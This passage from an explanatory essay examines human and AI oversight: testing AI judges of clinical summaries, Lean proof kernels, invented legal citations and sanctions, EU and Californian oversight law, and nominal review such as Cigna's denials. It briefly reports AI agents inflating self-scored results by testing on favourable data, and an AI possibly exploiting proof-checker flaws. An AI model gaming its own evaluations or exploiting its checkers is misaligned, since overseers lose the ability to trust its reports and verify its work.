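Hospitals and law firms can still use a program to check the parts that have exact rules. The errors left for people to catch will probably include the ones they find hardest. Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which AI judges noticed false additions to clinical notes but did little better than chance on omissions, which doctors also struggle to see. Exact rules can catch some omissions. For example, the hospital's software lists awaited test results that a draft leaves out.

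### Who checks the checker

As Naito objects, someone has to check an AI judge. If another AI does this, it needs checking too, and in principle the chain never ends.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that bugs in Lean's proof-checking kernel have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, agrees that AI agents are very good at finding such flaws. Lean therefore now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so trusting the new kernel depends partly on trusting the official one.

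This is somewhat circular but still useful. To get a false theorem past all the kernels, a proof would have to exploit a flaw in each, and several are independent programs written in different languages. Language models that judge prose have much more in common, including much of their training data. The record so far is also good. When Alpöge's proof appeared, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had needed retraction, though several results without one had.

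A hospital can't prove that an AI judge of discharge summaries is sound, but it can test the judge by planting errors, such as a wrong dose, in correct summaries. Staff know which errors they planted, so they don't need another checker to mark the judge's verdicts. If they plant 300 errors and the judge catches them all, the hospital can be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 1% of errors like those.

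The test's value depends on its cases, so some should come from real mistakes that doctors have confirmed. The hospital also needs to keep the cases from whoever builds the judge and repeat the test after every update. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zhong and colleagues in which AI agents that scored their own work inflated the results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data.

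The hospital should also test doctors and the judge together, because separate scores can't show how many errors both will miss. Suppose the judge flags 170 of 200 planted errors, and a doctor working alone would catch 60%, or 120. If the doctor acts on every correct warning, the total depends on how many of the other 30 the doctor finds:

| What happens with the 30 errors the judge passed | Found by the doctor | Total caught |
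|---|---|---|
| The doctor still catches 60% | 18 | 188 |
| The judge's all-clear cuts the doctor's catch rate by 44%, as help from Sonnet did | 10 | 180 |
| The doctor catches 5%, as testers did with commands that Anthropic's classifier had missed | 1 or 2 | 171 or 172 |

In every case, the doctor and the judge together catch far more errors than the doctor alone. But if the last row is the most accurate, the doctor will catch almost no additional errors by reading summaries the judge has passed, and would do better to look for the kinds of error the judge is known to miss.

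## Legal duties, blame and review in name only

A doctor who signs a discharge summary is usually responsible for it, even if language models checked it first. The same is true of lawyers and their court filings. Since 2023, judges have dealt with more than 2,000 cases in which someone relied on material that a language model had made up, most often citations of court decisions that do not exist. Anyone can usually find out within minutes whether a decision exists, so these cases are a good test of whether people do a quick check when the law expects it.

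### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and another signed the brief without checking it. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, notes that the judge found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and then misled the court, so the penalty was not for the mistake alone.

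The judge attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, then imported the fake decision into their databases, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had 2,334 entries on November 23, 2026. When Vaquill analysed it in October, 1,492 entries came from the United States, and 885 of those involved people representing themselves while 587 involved lawyers. In the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% of the 100 British entries also involve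 people representing themselves.

Most penalties are small. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. The largest payment was $110,204, in an Oregon case. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In November, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes, according to *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026).

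Academic reviewers have missed invented references too. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

### Who has to check

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. LawFuel's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief* describes two lawyers who told a court that a colleague had drafted a motion citing invented cases and that they had only signed it. The judge replied that "blind reliance on another attorney can be an improper delegation of this duty".

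In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed a client's filings had violated Rule 11. The lawyer who took responsibility for the errors had to pay $5,000 and lost permission to appear in the court, and two others had to pay $3,000 each, as Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports.

Supervisors can be liable as well. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes an apparently rare case in which a judge fined a California lawyer mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed invented citations. Under the order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a supervising lawyer should at minimum read and understand every filing and check its citations. Taken literally, this requires two people to check every filing, and a partner with ten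 busy juniors might spend most of their time checking.

Courts sometimes consider whether a lawyer had a real chance to check the filing. A federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

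A lawyer who knows about AI may still fail to check its output. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another Delaware lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He used an AI tool to help draft a brief and left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. His firm already had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 people. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalise the firm.

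His correction fixed only the errors that anyone could see. Fixing the rest would have required someone to read the decisions, and errors of that kind may be becoming more typical. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

### What the count leaves out

Charlotin states that the list does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. An invented case gets onto it only if someone notices and a court then discusses it. The number of entries therefore depends on four things:

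entries = *N* × *e*(1 − *c*) × *q*

Here *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *e* is the share of drafts with invented material, *c* is the share of those that the person filing catches and corrects, and *q* is the share of the uncorrected ones that a court catches and writes about.

Different levels of care can produce the same count. Suppose people file a million AI-assisted documents, 5% of the drafts contain invented material, the filers catch 95% of those, and courts discuss a fifth of the rest in writing. That gives 500 entries. With the same 5% error rate, there would also be 500 entries if people filed 200,000 documents, caught half of the faulty drafts, and courts discussed a tenth of the rest.

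Nobody has a good figure for *N*. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, but the survey didn't measure how many filings involved AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, but one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a study of self-representation in federal courts, puts the share at 13.9% of complaints, excluding those written on standard forms.

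*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, compares about 955 American entries with 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000. The rate among cases that involved AI could be much higher, because most of the 40 million may have involved none. If AI had helped with a fifth of them, the rate would be about one in 8,000. If courts had also written about only one in 100 of the affected cases, it would be about one in 80. Clio expects the real number to be higher than its count because some bad citations go unnoticed.

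### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

Penalties did not stop the early growth. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to early October. AI use was also growing quickly, so lawyers may have become more careful with each filing even as the total rose.

The worldwide number of cases per quarter has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

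Part of the decline may disappear as older decisions are found. Charlotin's list grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23 but contained only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters.

The evidence that citation errors fall as models improve is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with the early models to 1.23% with one from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and its successors may do better. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so lawyers have more to check.

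Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a rough way to look for an effect of sanctions. Lawyers can lose clients or a licence, so if the threat works, their share of the cases should fall. In June, UNC Law Library put that share at about 40% of 1,058 American entries. By October it was 39% of 1,492, and lawyers accounted for roughly 38% of the entries added in between. These figures show no sign that lawyers are improving faster than people who represent themselves, though a modest effect could easily be missed in a few months of rounded figures.

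Fines alone give lawyers little reason to check citations. Suppose looking up the 20 cases in a brief takes an hour, there is a 5% chance that one is invented, and there is a 50% chance that someone notices if so. About 27% of American entries involving lawyers record a payment. With a fine of $3,000, skipping the check would cost the lawyer about $20 on average, much less than an hour of their time is worth. Public embarrassment or a suspension would be far worse, which is probably why many lawyers check anyway.

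Some lawyers repeat the mistake. In a Mississippi case on Charlotin's list, the court identified five other cases in which the same firm or lawyer had admitted misusing AI. Liu and colleagues quote a judge who complained that lighter sanctions have not been enough to deter people. They also find lawyers saying they didn't check because they lacked time, which leaves the checking to opponents, court staff and judges.

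### What the law requires of a reviewer

Rule 11 holds a person responsible for the result but lets them decide how to check it. Other laws regulate human oversight itself. The best known is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging whether someone can repay a loan and helping judges research the law, but not a lawyer's own use of a chatbot.

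Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

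These duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since trained physicians in the experiments described earlier still followed ChatGPT's wrong advice. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a minimum time per case. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that the law presupposes reviewers have the capacity to examine everything they approve, whatever the volume.

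Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can usually give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

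A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision. Under guidance that European data protection authorities issued in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

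California's privacy regulations include a similar test. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must tell people about it and in many cases let them opt out. These duties do not apply if the decision involves a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

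Both the GDPR and the Californian rules give businesses a reason to add a human reviewer, because a decision with enough human involvement falls outside them. Regulators therefore need to find out what the reviewer does in practice. A business can easily write a job description that gives the reviewer authority to overrule the system, but this is little evidence that the reviewer reads the files.

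### Approving denials in 1.2 seconds

The clearest documented case of nominal review comes from health insurance and did not involve a language model. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2023, reported that the insurer's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

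Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. If a claim was for something not on the list, it went to a doctor, who could sign off on a large batch at once without opening the patients' files. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting inaccurate. It said that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that nobody went without care, because the reviews took place after treatment. But a patient whose claim Cigna refused could still face a bill. ProPublica's figures show that the doctors cannot have read the files, but not how many refusals were wrong. A simple comparison of codes may often have given the right answer.

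Courts can also approve claims they should refuse. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff or a judge must check the paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The audit left out applications the court had refused, where staff may have caught many errors, so these findings do not show that the court reviewed cases in name only.

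### How oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He finds that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's advice and often override it in the wrong cases. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not use at all, because the policies appear to provide a safeguard.

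Suppose a welfare agency wants software that predicts fraud, and critics say the predictions are unreliable. The agency promises that a caseworker will review each prediction. If caseworkers cannot tell good predictions from bad ones, their review protects nobody, but the promise may still get the software approved. When the software later harms someone, the vendor can say its software only gave advice, and the agency can say the caseworker made the decision.

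Under Green's proposal, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could examine and reject the plan. That seems a better rule than simply requiring a reviewer. The claim that oversight policies legitimise bad systems is harder to establish, since nobody can observe which systems governments would have adopted without those policies. Green's evidence is also about predictions, so it is of little use for judging checks as simple as looking up a citation.

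In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by taking the blame, despite having had limited control over what happened.

Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators and the press put much of the blame on the operators, although a control-room indicator had made an open valve appear closed. A caseworker who has two minutes per case and whose manager discourages overrides would be in a similar position.

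Most of the sanctioned lawyers do not fit Elish's description of a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. They chose to use the model, could have looked up the cases, and could have refused to sign. In several cases, judges placed the blame on a partner or supervisor of the person who did the work. A local lawyer in Delaware who received a brief at the last minute comes closer to Elish's description, and the judge did not fine him.

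### What is left of the case for a responsible person

Defenders of human responsibility can reply that liability makes people check. The experiment cited earlier supports this, since people who felt accountable verified more and showed less automation bias. Liability can also encourage honesty afterwards. Vaquill quotes two appeals courts saying they would probably, or might, have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been open about their mistakes.

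Liability can improve a check only if the reviewer is able to do it. A lawyer who fears a fine can look up the cited cases, but a caseworker can't find out whether someone will commit fraud next year. A caseworker who fears a lawsuit may instead approve whatever the software recommends, because that is easier to defend. Holding the agency liable would make more sense, since it can change the software or the workload.

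Another reply is that people are owed an answer from a human. Someone refused a loan or a medical treatment may want a person to listen, explain the decision and reconsider it. This can matter even if the model is more accurate than any employee. Article 22 reflects this idea by letting people contest a decision.

This is a good argument for appeals, but it does not show that a person must check every output beforehand. Appeals are limited as a safeguard because most people never make one. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal refusals from its system. Appeals also come too late if the decision has already caused harm.

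### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues set out four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively. The overseer needs enough power to change what the system does or its effects, and access to the relevant information in a form they can understand. They also need enough self-control to act on their own judgement, which exhaustion or distraction can prevent. Finally, their intentions must fit the role, so that they are trying to prevent harm rather than just clear a queue.

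Applied to the cases here, the conditions fail in different places:

| Reviewer | Power | Information | Self-control | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who signs a brief | Yes | Yes, with some effort | Weaker near a deadline | Often to finish quickly |
| Local lawyer sent a brief at the last minute | Could refuse to sign | Too little time to use it | Under heavy pressure | Probably suitable |
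| Person without a lawyer | Yes | Often missing | Usually | Usually suitable |
| Cigna's doctors | On paper | In files they did not open | Doubtful at that speed | Shaped by the employer |

The entries are judgements from published accounts, and individuals will differ, but they suggest which remedies might work. A fine can change the intentions of a lawyer who has everything else they need. It does much less for a person without a lawyer, who may not know that chatbots invent cases and, as Liu and colleagues note, has no access to commercial legal databases. Free tools for looking up citations would help that person more.

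Better information can help officials too. In the default judgment study, an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on requirements that took a lot of searching. Such a tool would have helped Cigna's doctors little unless the company had also given them time to use it and a reason to disagree.

California's test covers power and information but not self-control or intentions. Article 14's reference to automation bias is closer to self-control, and Article 26's requirement of support could cover workload, depending on how regulators interpret it. Regulators could get some of the evidence from the software's records, such as the time spent on each case. An average of 1.2 seconds proves that reviewers did not read the files, although a long time does not prove that they did.
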